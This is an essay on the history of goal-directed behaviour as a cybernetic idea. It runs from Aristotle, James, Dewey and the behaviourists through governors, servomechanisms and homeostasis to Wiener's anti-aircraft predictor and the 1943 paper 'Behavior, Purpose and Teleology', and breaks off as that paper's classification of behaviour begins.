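# Goals as a cybernetic concept: feedback and circular causation in explanations of behaviour

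## The problem of purpose before cybernetics

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in machines and living things, took shape in the 1940s. One of its first proposals addressed an old question in philosophy and psychology about what it means for behaviour to have a goal. In 1943 the mathematician Norbert Wiener and two colleagues answered, in effect, that behaviour has a goal when the difference between the current state and a reference state corrects it, much as the difference between a room's temperature and a thermostat's setting turns the heating on and off. A goal in this sense need not be something that anyone wants. Philosophers and psychologists have disputed ever since how much of "purpose" the proposal captures, and their dispute is hard to follow without knowing the difficulty that Wiener and his colleagues hoped to remove.

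### A cause that has not happened yet

A man goes jogging to improve his health. Any improvement will come only after weeks of running, so it cannot have caused him to run this morning, because causes precede their effects. Yet "to improve his health" seems a good explanation of why he is running, and most people would accept it. The puzzle of backward causation is that this explanation mentions only the goal, which lies in the future, while the causes of the behaviour lie in the past.

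Goals that never come about make the puzzle harder. The Harvard philosopher Ralph Barton Perry observed in 1918 that a creature can hunt for a pin when there is no pin to find (recounted in Nahas 2025, *Organisms as Agents*). Neither a present pin nor a future one can be what keeps that search going.

*Goal-directed behaviour* is behaviour that tends to reach or keep a certain state and changes when something gets in the way. *Teleology*, a word the philosopher Christian Wolff coined in 1728, is the explanation of a thing or an event by what it is for or what it leads to. Because teleology is a way of explaining behaviour rather than a feature of it, an observer can agree that a rat's behaviour is goal-directed and still doubt that the goal explains anything. Many scientists had this doubt. According to the philosopher Ernest Nagel, quoted in von Glasersfeld's *Teleology and the Concepts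 of Causation* (1990), they equated teleology with the belief that future events help to bring themselves about, a belief Nagel called "a species of superstition". In a milder objection, Bertrand Russell wrote in 1946 that asking "why?" of an event may mean asking what purpose it served or what earlier circumstances caused it. In his view, experience had shown that only the question about earlier circumstances leads to scientific knowledge.

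*Folk psychology*, the everyday explanation of actions by beliefs, desires and intentions, accounts for purposeful action without a cause in the future. The jogger wants to be healthier and believes that jogging will make him so, and he has both the desire and the belief before he starts running. According to von Glasersfeld, the jogger has learned from past experience to connect running, as a cause, with health, as an effect. He now represents that connection to himself and projects it into the future, and this present representation makes him go running.

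This is a good answer for adult human beings, but a limited one. Frogs and growing embryos also reach the same end by different routes, and few people would say that an embryo has beliefs. Even in the jogger's case, the desire leaves much of the behaviour unexplained. When he trips on a kerb, he recovers his balance in a fraction of a second, and his wish for better health does not determine which muscles must pull, or how hard.

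### From Aristotle to William James

Aristotle observed that when we are asked why a man is walking about, we reply "to be healthy" and think we have given the cause. He distinguished four kinds of answer to "why?": the matter a thing consists of, its form, the source of the change (the efficient cause), and the end for which it happens (the final cause). Von Glasersfeld finds two different ideas in the final cause. One fits the walker, who acts on what experience has taught him about walking and health. The other belongs to Aristotle's metaphysics, in which the whole world develops towards a highest good that nobody has yet experienced. Early modern physicists had no use for a cosmic goal of this kind and kept only the efficient cause. According to von Glasersfeld, later scientists who condemned all final causes rejected the harmless idea of acting on experience along with the objectionable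 idea of a cosmic goal.

By the end of the nineteenth century psychologists had taken up the question, and most of them knew it in the form William James gave it. In *Psychological Perspectives on Behavior*, Cziko retells the contrast that opens James's *Principles of Psychology* (1890). Iron filings fly to a magnet, but if a card covers the magnet, they press against the card and stay there. Romeo moves towards Juliet in as straight a line as the filings, but if a wall stands between them, he climbs it or finds another way round. Air bubbles rising through water stay trapped under an upturned jar, whereas a frog explores until it finds its way down and out past the rim. James described the difference as "the fixed end, the varying means".

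This amounts to testing whether an obstacle changes the path but not the end. Anyone can apply the test without settling what goes on inside the frog, and most later accounts of goal-directed behaviour, including the cybernetic one, keep some version of it. James drew a stronger conclusion. He took the pursuit of ends and the choice of means as the mark of a mind, and he held that in intelligent creatures the idea of the unrealised end helps determine what they do. This repeats the folk-psychological answer and leaves the same gap. The filings fail the test because their motion does not depend on whether they are making progress, but James did not say what physical arrangement in the frog makes it different.

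### The reflex arc and the behaviourists

The leading candidate for such an arrangement was the reflex arc, in which a stimulus excites a sense organ, the excitation passes through the nervous centres, and a movement follows. In the textbook case, a child sees a candle, reaches for it, burns their fingers and pulls back. John Dewey, in *The Reflex Arc Concept in Psychology* (1896), objected that this account divides a continuous activity into separate parts and then cannot explain how they fit together. The sequence starts with looking, which already involves movements of the eyes, head and body. Sight guides the arm throughout the reach, and if the eye wanders, the arm takes up another task. The reaching in turn keeps the eye on the candle, and the burn changes how the child sees bright lights afterwards. Dewey concluded that psychologists had mistaken a circuit for an arc: "the motor response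 determines the stimulus, just as truly as sensory stimulus determines movement."

Dewey added that nothing is a stimulus or a response in itself. A sudden noise means something different to someone reading a book than to someone keeping watch on a lonely night, because each hears it during a different activity. He therefore called stimulus and response "teleological distinctions", names for the parts that events play in reaching or maintaining an end. Haynes (1985), in *The effect of closed-loop causality*, contrasts Dewey's argument with the habit of treating stimulus and response as separate, like two billiard balls, and reads it as a forerunner of the control theories of the 1970s.

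Dewey described behaviour as a circuit, but he did not identify what determines whether a circuit corrects a movement or drives it further off course. He also took the end of an action as given. He used it to define what counts as a stimulus, but did not explain how a nervous system comes to have an end.

American psychology mostly took the opposite approach. Watson (1913), in *Psychology as the Behaviorist Views it*, proposed to do without "consciousness", "mind" and "mental states" and to describe men and animals alike in terms of stimulus, response and habit. He wrote that in a finished psychology one could predict the response from the stimulus and the stimulus from the response. His main target was introspection, in which trained observers reported on their own experience, but his proposal also excluded purposes along with other mental concepts.

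The behaviourists had a reply to the puzzle of backward causation. According to Edward Thorndike's law of effect, which he based on watching cats and dogs escape from boxes, an animal tends to repeat an act that has brought it satisfaction. So the cat pulls the loop of string because pulling it opened the door before, and the coming escape is not a cause of the pull. When B. F. Skinner later wrote that "behavior is shaped and maintained by its consequences", he meant past consequences, as von Glasersfeld points out.

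It is hard to explain by reward why animals reach the same end by varying means. A rat that has earned food by pressing a lever with its right paw will also press it with its left paw or its nose. Cziko asks how rewarding one movement could strengthen all the others that have the same effect. Skinner dealt with this by defining an "operant" as the whole class of acts that share an effect on the environment, but this definition describes what James had noticed and does not explain it.

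### What psychologists meant by a goal

Some behaviourists kept the concept of purpose. In 1915 Edwin Holt, who taught at Harvard, imagined a swimming creature with a light-sensitive spot on one side of its body and, on the other side, a fin that beats whenever light strikes the spot. With this one reflex the creature can only turn in a circle. With a second spot and fin arranged the opposite way, it swims towards the light. When it veers, the light strikes the opposite spot, the opposite fin beats, and the creature swings back. Nahas presents this thought experiment as an example of what he calls purposive behaviourism, the view that purpose belongs to a whole organism's behaviour towards things around it and is absent from any single reflex. Holt's creature corrects its own course, since each turn alters the light that governs the next turn. Holt, however, was interested in the need for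 the reflexes to be organised together and was not seeking a general theory of correction.

Edward Tolman, who had attended Holt's courses, made the view into a research programme. His *Purposive Behavior in Animals and Men* appeared in 1932, and he meant the title literally. According to a review of the book, Tolman defined purpose by persistence and "docility", meaning teachableness. A rat has food as its goal if it keeps going until it reaches the food and its route improves with experience. An experimenter can record both, and by this definition even a single-celled paramecium behaves purposively. Tolman also insisted on describing behaviour at the "molar" level, by what it achieves. For example, we can say that a man is driving home to dinner without knowing which muscles he uses.

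The best-known evidence came from his student D. A. Macfarlane. Rats learned to swim through a maze to a food box. Macfarlane then put in a raised floor so that they had to wade. If the rats had learned a chain of swimming movements, they would have had to learn the maze again, but after a single run to adjust they did as well wading as swimming. Cziko infers that the rats had learned where the food was and how to get there. The experiment is strong evidence against a fixed sequence of movements, but it does not show how the rat turns what it has learned into the right movements, whether it is swimming or wading.

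Tolman had trouble saying where purpose was located. At first he held that it lay in the behaviour itself, and he criticised the British psychologist William McDougall for inferring it. His student Zing-Yang Kuo then accused him of doing the same. Nahas reports that by 1928 Tolman had conceded that he inferred purposes, but argued that they were still objective because he did not define them by how they feel. *Edward Tolman*, from the University of Texas at El Paso (UTEP), describes a similar hesitation in how he wrote as if the rat were carrying out a plan while still calling himself a behaviourist. He explained the underlying mechanism by falling back on long chains of stimulus-response connections inside the animal, an idea that his own experiments had put in doubt.

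Clark Hull of Yale wanted above all to find the mechanism of adaptive behaviour. In *Mind, Mechanism, and Adaptive Behavior* (1937) he remarked that people had long credited such behaviour to a special agent or substance called "mind", and he set out to explain it without one. For Hull, a goal was the reward at the end of a sequence of acts, typically food at the end of a maze. His goal-gradient hypothesis of 1932 held that the reward strengthens the acts nearest to it most and earlier acts progressively less. If so, a rat should come to prefer the shorter of two paths, because the first step of the short path is closer to the food, and should run faster as it nears the end.

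Hull also tried to explain how an animal can reach the same goal by different means. In *The Concept of the Habit-Family Hierarchy and Maze Learning* (1934), he pointed out that a single stimulus can excite many different responses. If several learned routes lead from the same start to the same food, they form a family ranked from strongest to weakest, and when something blocks the strongest, the next one takes over. Hull also described how something in the present could stand in for the future reward. After a number of runs, small parts of the eating response, such as chewing or salivating, begin to occur early in the maze, and the sensations they produce can help trigger the right turn. *Clark Hull* (UTEP) explains that this "fractional anticipatory goal response" let Hull describe in stimulus-response terms what others would call an expectation of food.

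Of the psychologists of the period, Hull came closest to a mechanism, and he removed the backward causation without appealing to a mind. But he explained only how an animal chooses among habits it already has. The strength of a habit depends on past rewards, not on how far off course the rat is at the moment, so it cannot make larger deviations produce larger corrections.

Kurt Lewin, who worked in Berlin until he emigrated to the United States in 1933, began with people and their needs. He pictured a person's situation as a field of regions, some attractive and some repellent. A need or an intention creates a tension in the person, which makes some region of the field attractive, and that region is the goal. The person then moves towards it, going round barriers if necessary, until reaching it releases the tension. His student Maria Ovsiankina found some support for this in 1928. She interrupted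 people in the middle of small tasks, and most of them went back to the task unprompted as soon as they could. Lewin's tension is a present state that lasts until the goal is reached, so it explains much of how a goal that lies in the future can affect behaviour now. But Lewin borrowed "tension" and "force" from physics, and no one could identify the process in the nervous system that compared where a person was with where the tension would end.

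### Vitalism and the denial of purpose

Two general answers lay behind the psychologists' disputes. Vitalists held that living things contain a special force or principle that physics and chemistry leave out. Their best evidence came from embryology. In 1891 the German biologist Hans Driesch separated the two cells of a sea-urchin embryo after its first division, and each cell grew into a complete, though smaller, larva. Driesch could not think of a machine that would still build the whole after losing half of itself, and he came to attribute the result to a non-physical agency, which he called "entelechy", a word he took from Aristotle. The experiment was sound, and it showed James's pattern of a fixed end reached by varying means in a creature without a brain. The explanation was much weaker, because saying that an entelechy restores the embryo adds nothing to the observation that the embryo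 recovers. Von Glasersfeld gives the standard complaint against such life forces, which is that nobody had a model of how one might work or a way to measure it, and that the same force could be used to answer almost any question.

The opposite answer was that purposes explain nothing, and that a complete list of stimuli and responses would leave nothing for them to explain. This usefully led researchers to look for causes they could test, but they still had to explain the wading rats. McDougall, who thought mechanism and teleology incompatible, complained in 1923 that his opponents could not keep to their own rule. They talked of "drives" and "determining tendencies", which he considered purposive terms "thinly disguised". One can accept this complaint without accepting McDougall's own position, since even Hull, the strictest of system-builders, could not describe a rat in a maze without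 the word "goal".

Some people had seen for a while that the choice between vitalism and mechanism was a bad one. In a 1916 passage quoted by Nahas, the Princeton psychologist Howard Warren wrote that neither side had adequately explained purpose, and that a closer look at it might reveal common ground. His example was the governor, a device that keeps a wheel turning at a steady speed. He thought this was a purposive mechanical process, and that nobody needed to suppose an entelechy inside the regulator to explain it.

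## Feedback control in machines and bodies up to 1940

The governor, Warren's example in 1916, was already an old device. James Watt had put one on his steam engines in the late 1780s, and a Greek mechanic in Alexandria had built a water clock on the same principle about two thousand years earlier. Both machines contain a *feedback loop*, in which a system's output affects its later input. In Watt's engine, the speed alters the supply of steam, which then alters the speed.

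### The parts of a loop

A heated room has all the parts of a simple control system. Turning the thermostat's dial to 20 °C sets the *reference value*, or set-point, towards which the system brings the room's temperature. A thermometer is the sensor. A comparator subtracts the measured temperature from the reference value to give the *error*. The heater is the effector, the part that acts on the room. Anything outside the loop that pushes the temperature away from 20 °C, such as an open window or a cold night, is a *disturbance*. *Origins of the Servo Motor* (1996) gives much the same list for automatic controllers, although engineers usually call the effector an "actuator".

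Suppose the room is at 20 degrees and a cold wind cools it to 19. A little later the thermometer registers 19, the comparator produces an error of 1 degree, and the error turns the heater on. As heat spreads through the room, the reading rises towards 20 and the error shrinks. When the error is gone the heater turns off, and it stays off until the room has cooled enough to start the cycle again. This is *negative feedback*, because the heating reduces the error that turned it on.

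The heater responds to a dial that someone has already set and a temperature that the thermometer has already measured. The room warms afterwards, so thermostats, at least, pose no puzzle of backward causation.

The system also needs no information about the wind. The heater corrects the error in the same way whether the room cools because a window is open or because a crowd of guests has left. This is part of what James noticed in the frog, which reaches the same end in spite of obstacles. But the frog tries new routes, while the heater can only increase or decrease the heat it supplies.

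A single component can serve several functions in a control system, as in the lavatory cistern that Cziko describes in *The Engineering of Purpose*. After a flush, the float sinks with the water and opens a valve, and the incoming water lifts the float until the valve shuts. The float and its link to the valve together act as both sensor and comparator, and moving the float along the link changes the reference value. Cziko calls the causation circular because the float affects the water level and the water level affects the float. Whether this is a special kind of cause was not actively debated until after the Second World War.

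### How much a loop corrects

Many household thermostats turn the heating fully on or fully off. Under *proportional control*, which has easier algebra, a room 2 degrees too cold gets twice as much heat as a room 1 degree too cold. Hull's theory of habits in rats had no such link between deviation and correction.

Let b be the temperature at which the room would settle without heating, and let u be the number of degrees that the heating adds. The room's temperature y is then

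y = b + u.

Let r be the reference value and K the *gain*, which is the number of degrees of heating for each degree of error. Then

u = K(r − y).

The temperature depends on the heating and the heating depends on the temperature, so one has to solve the two equations together. Substituting for u gives y = b + Kr − Ky, and collecting the terms in y gives

y = (b + Kr) / (1 + K).

With a reference value of 20 and a gain of 9, a room that would be at 10 degrees without heating settles at (10 + 180)/10, or 19. If colder weather lowers the unheated temperature to 0, the heated room settles at 180/10, or 18, so the feedback loop reduces a 10-degree drop to 1 degree.

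Under proportional control, the room never quite reaches 20, even with a heater that works properly, because zero error would mean zero heating and the room would cool towards b. When the unheated temperature is 10, keeping the room at 19 takes 9 degrees of heating, which a gain of 9 produces from an error of 1 degree. In general the remaining error, which engineers call the offset, is (r − b)/(1 + K). A higher gain makes it smaller. With K at 99, the room settles at 19.9 in the milder weather and 19.8 in the colder. No finite gain removes the offset altogether unless the unheated room would be at 20 anyway.

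The formula holds only within the heater's range. On a hot day when the room would be at 25 without heating, u is negative, and the system would need a cooler as well.

### How correction fails

The gain can be too high. The algebra describes a room whose temperature has settled, and if the correction is too strong, the temperature may never settle.

A ship shows this more simply than a room, because a ship keeps its new heading after a turn, while a room leaks heat. Suppose a ship is 10 degrees off course. The helmsman reads the compass at regular intervals, and each time he makes a turn that removes g times the error he has just read. The error that remains is the old error minus g times the old error:

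next error = (1 − g) × last error.

If g is 0.5, the errors run 10, 5, 2.5, 1.25 and shrink towards zero. If g is 1.5, they run 10, −5, 2.5, −1.25. The ship crosses its course at every turn but ends up closer each time. If g is 2.5, the errors run 10, −15, 22.5, −33.75. Each turn is in the right direction but so large that it creates a bigger error on the other side. The dividing line is g = 2, where the ship swings between 10 and −10 indefinitely.

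Delay makes overshooting worse. If g is 1.5, which was safe before, but the helmsman acts on the previous compass reading instead of the latest one, the errors grow. At first he has no earlier reading, so the ship stays 10 degrees off for one more interval. The next errors are −5, −20, −12.5, 17.5 and 36.25 degrees. After the ship has crossed its course, he is still correcting the old error, so he turns it further the wrong way. A room overshoots its set temperature in the same way if the radiators go on giving out heat long after the thermostat has turned them off. A gain that works well in a quick system can therefore make the errors grow in a slow one. In 1943 Wiener and his colleagues compared oscillations of this kind to the tremor of patients with damage to the cerebellum.

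*Positive feedback* enlarges the error. In the ship's formula, it corresponds to a negative g. With g at −0.5, the errors run 10, 15, 22.5, 33.75, all on the same side. Cziko's example is a microphone so close to its loudspeaker that it picks up the amplified sound and sends it round again until the system howls. Holding something at a reference value requires negative feedback, with a strength that suits the speed of the system.

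### Furnaces, mills and Maxwell's governors

Engineers built feedback loops long before anyone could do these calculations. Bissell, in *A History of Automatic Control*, counts the temperature regulator of the Dutch inventor Cornelis Drebbel as the first independent European feedback system. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Taking a Look Back at Control*, Drebbel made it in 1620 for an incubator for chickens and ducks, in which mercury opened and closed the ventilators, and the same device later controlled the air to a furnace. Drebbel left no written account, so the surviving descriptions are by other people. Bissell reports that the device had screws with which the user could set the temperature it kept, its reference value.

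Watt's governor came from flour mills. Millstones tend to separate as they turn faster, which spoils the flour, so eighteenth-century millwrights used spinning weights to sense the speed and press the stones back together. Watt's partner Matthew Boulton saw such a device at the Albion Mill in London, and their firm adapted it for the steam engine. As the engine speeds up, two metal balls on a rotating shaft swing outwards and partly close the steam valve. When it slows, the balls sink and let in more steam. Boulton and Watt did not try to patent the idea, which the millwright Thomas Mead had essentially already patented. They tried to keep it secret, but a copy appeared in 1793.

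As governors spread, complaints about them increased. They left a lasting error in speed, called an offset, whenever the load changed. They also responded slowly, and friction in the mechanism could make the engine "hunt", alternately speeding up and slowing down.

The physicist James Clerk Maxwell came to the problem through electricity. According to the Cavendish Laboratory's *Fleeming Jenkins' centrifugal governor*, the experiments to determine the ohm, the unit of electrical resistance, required a coil that spun at a steady speed, and Maxwell worked on them with the engineer Fleeming Jenkin, who designed a governor for the purpose. In a paper of 1868, Maxwell, in *On Governors*, considered a machine with driving power P and resistance R, and a regulator that brakes it with a force F for each unit of speed above the normal speed V. He found that its final speed is

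V + (P − R)/F.

If the driving power rises, the machine runs permanently faster. This is the same offset as before, and a larger F makes it smaller. Maxwell thought that such devices should be called "moderators", and he kept "governor" for machines that return to exactly the normal speed. The Clerk Maxwell Foundation notes that Watt's governor is a moderator by this definition.

A true governor keeps correcting for as long as there is an error, and the corrections add up. In the heated room, it would turn the boiler up a little more every minute that the room is below 20. When the room reaches 20, the boiler stays at the setting it has reached, so the heating can continue with no error. Engineers now call this *integral* control.

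It also makes oscillation more likely. Maxwell distinguished four things that may happen after a disturbance, which correspond to the ship's four sequences without delay. The error may grow steadily (g = −0.5), shrink steadily (g = 0.5), swing more and more widely (g = 2.5) or swing less and less (g = 1.5). Only the two in which the error dies away are acceptable in a governor. Jenkin could adjust the strength of his governor. As he increased it, regulation became faster, until the governor broke into what Maxwell called "a dancing motion" and the main shaft began to jerk.

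Maxwell also calculated when this would happen. In Jenkin's governor, excess speed turns a movable wheel, and the wheel tightens a brake. The motion is stable only if

(F/M + Y/B) × (Y/B) > G/B.

Here M and B measure the inertia of the machine and of the governor's moving piece, F is the force produced by each unit of excess speed, G is the strength of the brake, and Y is the drag on the moving piece. Since G is on one side and Y on the other, a stronger brake needs more drag to prevent overshooting. To add drag, Maxwell proposed hanging a weight from the moving piece in a thick liquid.

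He could not solve the problem for more complicated machines and left it to the mathematicians. Edward Routh won a Cambridge prize for a general solution in 1877, and Adolf Hurwitz in Zurich later found an equivalent one independently. According to Bissell, few engineers of the time were concerned with such analysis, though by the end of the century they had effective governors for many uses and graphical methods for designing how a governor would run once it had settled.

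### Ships, telephones and servomechanisms

A governor usually keeps one speed, but a ship's steering engine must follow changing commands. It is a *servomechanism*, a machine that uses negative feedback to make its position or motion follow a command or a target. The helmsman's wheel sets the reference value, and the engine moves the rudder until the rudder's position matches it. Steering engines with feedback appeared in the mid-nineteenth century.

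In the early twentieth century the American inventor Elmer Sperry automated the helmsman's work. His autopilot had two feedback loops, one inside the other. The outer loop used a gyrocompass to sense the ship's heading, and the inner loop controlled the motor that worked the steering engine. Sperry had noticed that an experienced helmsman turns the wheel back before the ship reaches its course, to keep the ship from swinging past it, and he built an "anticipator" to do the same.

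Nicholas Minorsky, who had studied ship steering in the Russian Navy before he emigrated to the United States, published a theory of steering in 1922. In modern terms, he recommended a rudder angle with three components. The first is proportional to the current heading error. The second depends on how fast the error is changing, and eases the rudder off as the ship swings back towards its course, much as an experienced helmsman does. The third depends on the accumulated error, as in Maxwell's true governors, and can hold the ship on course against a steady crosswind. Few people read the paper. By the end of the 1930s factories could buy controllers that combined all three components, but according to Bennett's *Development of the PID controller* (1993), there was no established method for choosing the settings.

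Telephone engineers arrived at negative feedback by another road. Harold Black of Bell Laboratories wanted amplifiers for long-distance lines that would not distort speech or weaken as their vacuum tubes aged. In August 1927, on the Hudson River ferry, he realised that he could build an amplifier with far more power than he needed and give most of it up by subtracting a fraction of the output from the input. If A is the raw amplification and β the fraction fed back, the amplification of the whole is

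A / (1 + Aβ).

The denominator has the same form as in the equation for the heated room. If A is 10,000 and β is 0.01, the whole circuit amplifies the signal about 99 times. If the tubes age and A drops to 5,000, it still amplifies about 98 times. The amplification depends almost entirely on β, which cheap, stable components can set.

Black's amplifiers could start to oscillate, just as governors could, and he passed the problem to his colleague Harry Nyquist. A signal takes time to travel round the loop, and at some frequencies the delay makes the feedback add to the input instead of subtracting from it. Roughly speaking, if the signal returns at full strength at such a frequency, the oscillation sustains itself. Nyquist's criterion of 1932 let engineers check for this from measurements of the circuit, without writing equations for every part.

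Harold Hazen and others at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) needed fast and accurate servomechanisms for the mechanical computers they were building. Science News' *From the July 29, 1933, issue* (1933) reported that the new MIT device finished its work within a twentieth of a second, whereas other "robots" achieved their purpose only by repeatedly overshooting and undershooting. Hazen published the theory of such machines in 1934. In *Harold Hazen and the Theory and Design of Servomechanisms*, Bennett (1984) ranks this paper in influence with those of Maxwell and Nyquist.

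Even so, Hazen gave no analysis of stability. He seems to have known Nyquist's work, but Bissell concludes that he, like almost all his contemporaries, did not see how closely a servomechanism resembles a feedback amplifier. Engineers in the 1930s had most of the theory, but it was scattered among people who worked on engines, ships, factories and telephones. The earliest title in MIT's *The First Dozen Control Books in English* dates from 1942. These engineers were also not trying to explain purpose. The magazine's reporter could write of a robot's "purpose" without objection because nobody was using the machine to decide what a purpose is.

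### Regulation in the body

Physiologists, by contrast, had long talked about what bodily processes are for. In lectures published in 1859, the French physiologist Claude Bernard argued that the tissues of higher animals live in an internal environment of blood and other fluids, which has its own temperature, rather than directly in the outside world. He proposed that this temperature stays constant because the nervous system keeps the production and loss of heat in balance. In his last book, of 1878, he called the constancy of the internal environment "the condition of free and independent life". A bird, for example, can stay active in the cold because its temperature does not follow the weather as a frog's does.

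Walter Cannon, a physiologist at Harvard, took up the idea and in 1926 coined the word *homeostasis* for the body's maintenance of variables such as temperature within limits. He chose "homeo-", from the Greek for "similar", to allow for some variation. His most detailed example was blood sugar. According to *Rediscovering Bernard and Cannon* (Bechtel and Bich, 2024), Cannon gave the normal range as 70 to 130 milligrams per decilitre. Above 130, some of the sugar passes into loose tissue under the skin and around the muscles, and the liver and muscles store some as glycogen. Above about 180, sugar spills over into the kidneys. Below 70, glycogen turns back into sugar, and serious symptoms begin only at around 45.

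Bechtel and Bich argue that neither Bernard nor Cannon used the idea of a set-point, and that nothing in Cannon's account of how the body regulates sugar compares a measured value with a target. Sugar flows into the tissue when there is a lot of it and out again when there is less, as water might soak into a sponge. Later textbooks often described this process as a thermostat for sugar. Bechtel and Bich argue that Cannon cared about keeping conditions fit for life, and thought that the body did this by many methods at once.

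The processes Cannon described have no separate comparator, but they can still be negative feedback, since Watt's governor has no separate comparator either. In 1925 Cannon wrote of "an automatic arrangement" in which a tendency to change increases whatever resists the change. This describes negative feedback fairly well, even though it names no reference value.

Cannon did not have the engineers' mathematics. He could list the processes that bring blood sugar back towards normal, but without a measure of gain he could not predict how far a given disturbance would shift it, and he had no test for when a correction would arrive too late and overshoot. Physiologists had no proportional law for body temperature until 1965, when Harold Hammel proposed one with a set-point and a gain. They still dispute whether anything in the brain corresponds to its set-point.

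By 1940 physiologists could describe regulation in living things but not calculate it. Engineers had ways to calculate it in machines, but they made no claims about living things. Few people knew both fields. However, the Mexican physiologist Arturo Rosenblueth was an associate of Cannon's at Harvard, and Norbert Wiener had worked with Hazen's group on the MIT computers.

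## The 1943 redefinition of purpose

Rosenblueth held a monthly dinner at Harvard Medical School, where someone read a paper on scientific method and the others criticised it freely. Wiener met him there and became a regular. Wiener (1948) writes in *Cybernetics* that, long before they had a specific area to work in, the two men agreed that the best opportunities in science lay in the gaps between established fields. They later found such a gap through Wiener's war work.

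### The anti-aircraft predictor

In September 1940, as German bombers attacked Britain, Wiener wrote to Vannevar Bush, who ran American war research, to offer his services (Galison, *The Ontology of the Enemy*, 1994). By the end of the year he was working on how to aim anti-aircraft guns. A shell could take 20 seconds to reach its target. A bomber flying at 100 metres a second would travel 2 kilometres in that time, so the gunners had to aim at where the plane would be when the shell arrived.

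The simplest way to predict the plane's path is to assume that it will fly straight. This is often right, because a plane that weaves spends longer within range. But once the first shells burst, the pilot will probably swerve. Wiener thought the plane's path would still be partly predictable, because too sharp a turn makes the pilot black out and may break up the plane, the controls take time to act, and a man under fire tends to do what he was trained to do.

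The National Defense Research Committee, which paid for the work, gave Wiener a contract in December 1940, and he hired Julian Bigelow, an engineer who had worked for Sperry's company and IBM. Mindell (1996), in *Datum for its Own Annihilation*, reconstructs the project from the committee's files. Wiener and Bigelow's first design followed smooth curves well but oscillated violently whenever the curve had a corner. They then turned to statistics. In a simplified form of their method, x(t) is the plane's position at second t, and the predictor estimates the position h seconds later as a weighted sum of the positions so far:

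estimate of x(t + h) = w₀x(t) + w₁x(t − 1) + w₂x(t − 2) + …

Suppose a plane is flying straight at a constant speed. To predict its position one second ahead, the weight on its current position, w₀, is 2, the weight on its position a second earlier, w₁, is −1, and the other weights are zero. If the plane has gone from 100 metres to 200 in the last second, its predicted position a second later is 2 × 200 − 100 = 300 metres. Wiener's method chooses the weights that minimise the average squared error, given how the plane's earlier motion has been related to its later motion. A plane that sways regularly from side to side therefore gets different weights from one that flies straight. The machine also compared its earlier predictions with the plane's actual path and used the difference to improve the next prediction.

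In July 1942 Wiener and Bigelow demonstrated the predictor to the committee. George Stibitz of Bell Laboratories, who operated it, said it felt like having his mind read. Warren Weaver, who led the committee's work on aiming guns, wondered whether it was "a useful miracle or a useless miracle".

The predictor had several practical faults. The theory assumed a very long record of the plane's flight, but gunners had only a few seconds. Because it minimised the squared error, it treated a miss of 100 metres as four times as bad as a miss of 50, although any shell that bursts more than about ten metres from the plane is useless. The electronics were also elaborate.

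To get more data on how people fly and aim, Wiener and Bigelow toured military bases and set up an experiment at MIT in which a person tried to follow a moving spot of light on a wall. The Los Angeles Review of Books describes the experiment as a failed attempt to model a pilot's evasive manoeuvres. By November Bigelow thought the statistical method had no practical use in aiming guns at that time. On recorded flights it did only slightly better than a far simpler design by Hendrik Bode of Bell Laboratories, and the committee ended the project in January 1943. Wiener objected that two recorded flights were too few to judge by. Mindell is not sure that the technical reasons fully explain the decision, since the work had cost little more than $30,000. He suspects that Wiener did not fit in with the committee, but found no document confirming it.

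### From the gun to the hand

Because a person always flew the plane and another usually aimed the gun, Wiener and Bigelow needed to know how people control their movements. They concluded that feedback was an important part of this control. Wiener later wrote that when we pick up a pencil, we decide to pick it up, not which muscles to contract. Something in the nervous system must then register, moment by moment, how much of the action remains.

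If feedback guides the hand, the hand should sometimes fail as governors and steering engines do. Wiener and Bigelow asked Rosenblueth whether any illness makes patients overshoot when they reach for something and then oscillate uncontrollably. He answered at once that there was such a condition, called purpose tremor. It often follows injury to the cerebellum, a part of the brain that helps coordinate movement.

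The three men set out their view in a seven-page paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow, 1943). It appeared in the month the predictor project ended, but Mindell notes that Rosenblueth had already spoken about their joint work at a meeting in May 1942, two months before the demonstration. So the paper's main idea came out of the work on the predictor, but not out of its failure.

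Galison has given the best-known interpretation of this wartime origin. In a 2003 interview with Sina Najafi, titled *The Ontology of the Enemy*, he argues that Wiener's theory of purpose began as a picture of an enemy. The gunners could not question the pilot or even see him, so Wiener treated pilot and plane together as a "black box", known only by its inputs and outputs. If the plane swayed every two seconds, it made no difference whether the cause was the pilot, a design fault or a gust of wind. Wiener then treated the Allied gunner in the same way, although he could have asked him what he was thinking, and later extended the treatment to everyone. By then, in Galison's view, Wiener thought self-correcting motion might be all there is to intention.

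This explains well why the 1943 paper insists on inputs and outputs. But Mindell's evidence suggests that the idea of a person as a servomechanism did not depend on thinking about an enemy. In May 1941 Harold Hazen, whose theory of servomechanisms had appeared in 1934, visited the army's anti-aircraft researchers and recommended studying "the human being as a servo". Hazen was thinking of operators on his own side, whom researchers could interview. By late 1942 psychologists at several American universities were testing how well people track targets. Mindell concludes that Wiener gave inspired expression to a view already taking shape among engineers. Wiener was also freer to publish it, because he no longer had secret contracts.

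Other historians give broader accounts. Ronald Kline's *The Cybernetics Moment* has two main characters, according to the review in Technology and Society: Wiener, and Claude Shannon of Bell Laboratories, who worked on secret communications during the war. Pickering, in *The Birth of Cybernetics*, accepts that the 1943 paper grew out of the predictor, but he connects its comparison of machines with organisms to Rosenblueth's thinking. In his book about British cybernetics, according to the review *Cybernetics in Action*, he sets a science of the brain against the "standard origin story" of mathematics meeting engineering. In *Brains, selves and spirituality in the history of cybernetics* (2008), he calls the brain "just another organ of the body", one concerned with acting in the world more than with thinking. This view challenges Galison's account of cybernetics as a whole more than his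 account of the 1943 paper.

### The classification

Rosenblueth and colleagues define an object's *output* as any change it produces in its surroundings, its *input* as any outside event that changes the object, and *behaviour* as any change in a thing with respect to its surroundings. They call a study "behavioristic" if it relates outputs to inputs and leaves out the object's internal structure. They then divide behaviour into two classes, divide one of those into two, and so on.

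"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" first divides behaviour by its source of energy. In *active* behaviour, the object itself supplies the energy of its output. In *passive* behaviour, the energy comes from outside, as with a thrown stone. A bird's soaring is also passive by this definition, because the bird controls the energy of the air but does not supply it.

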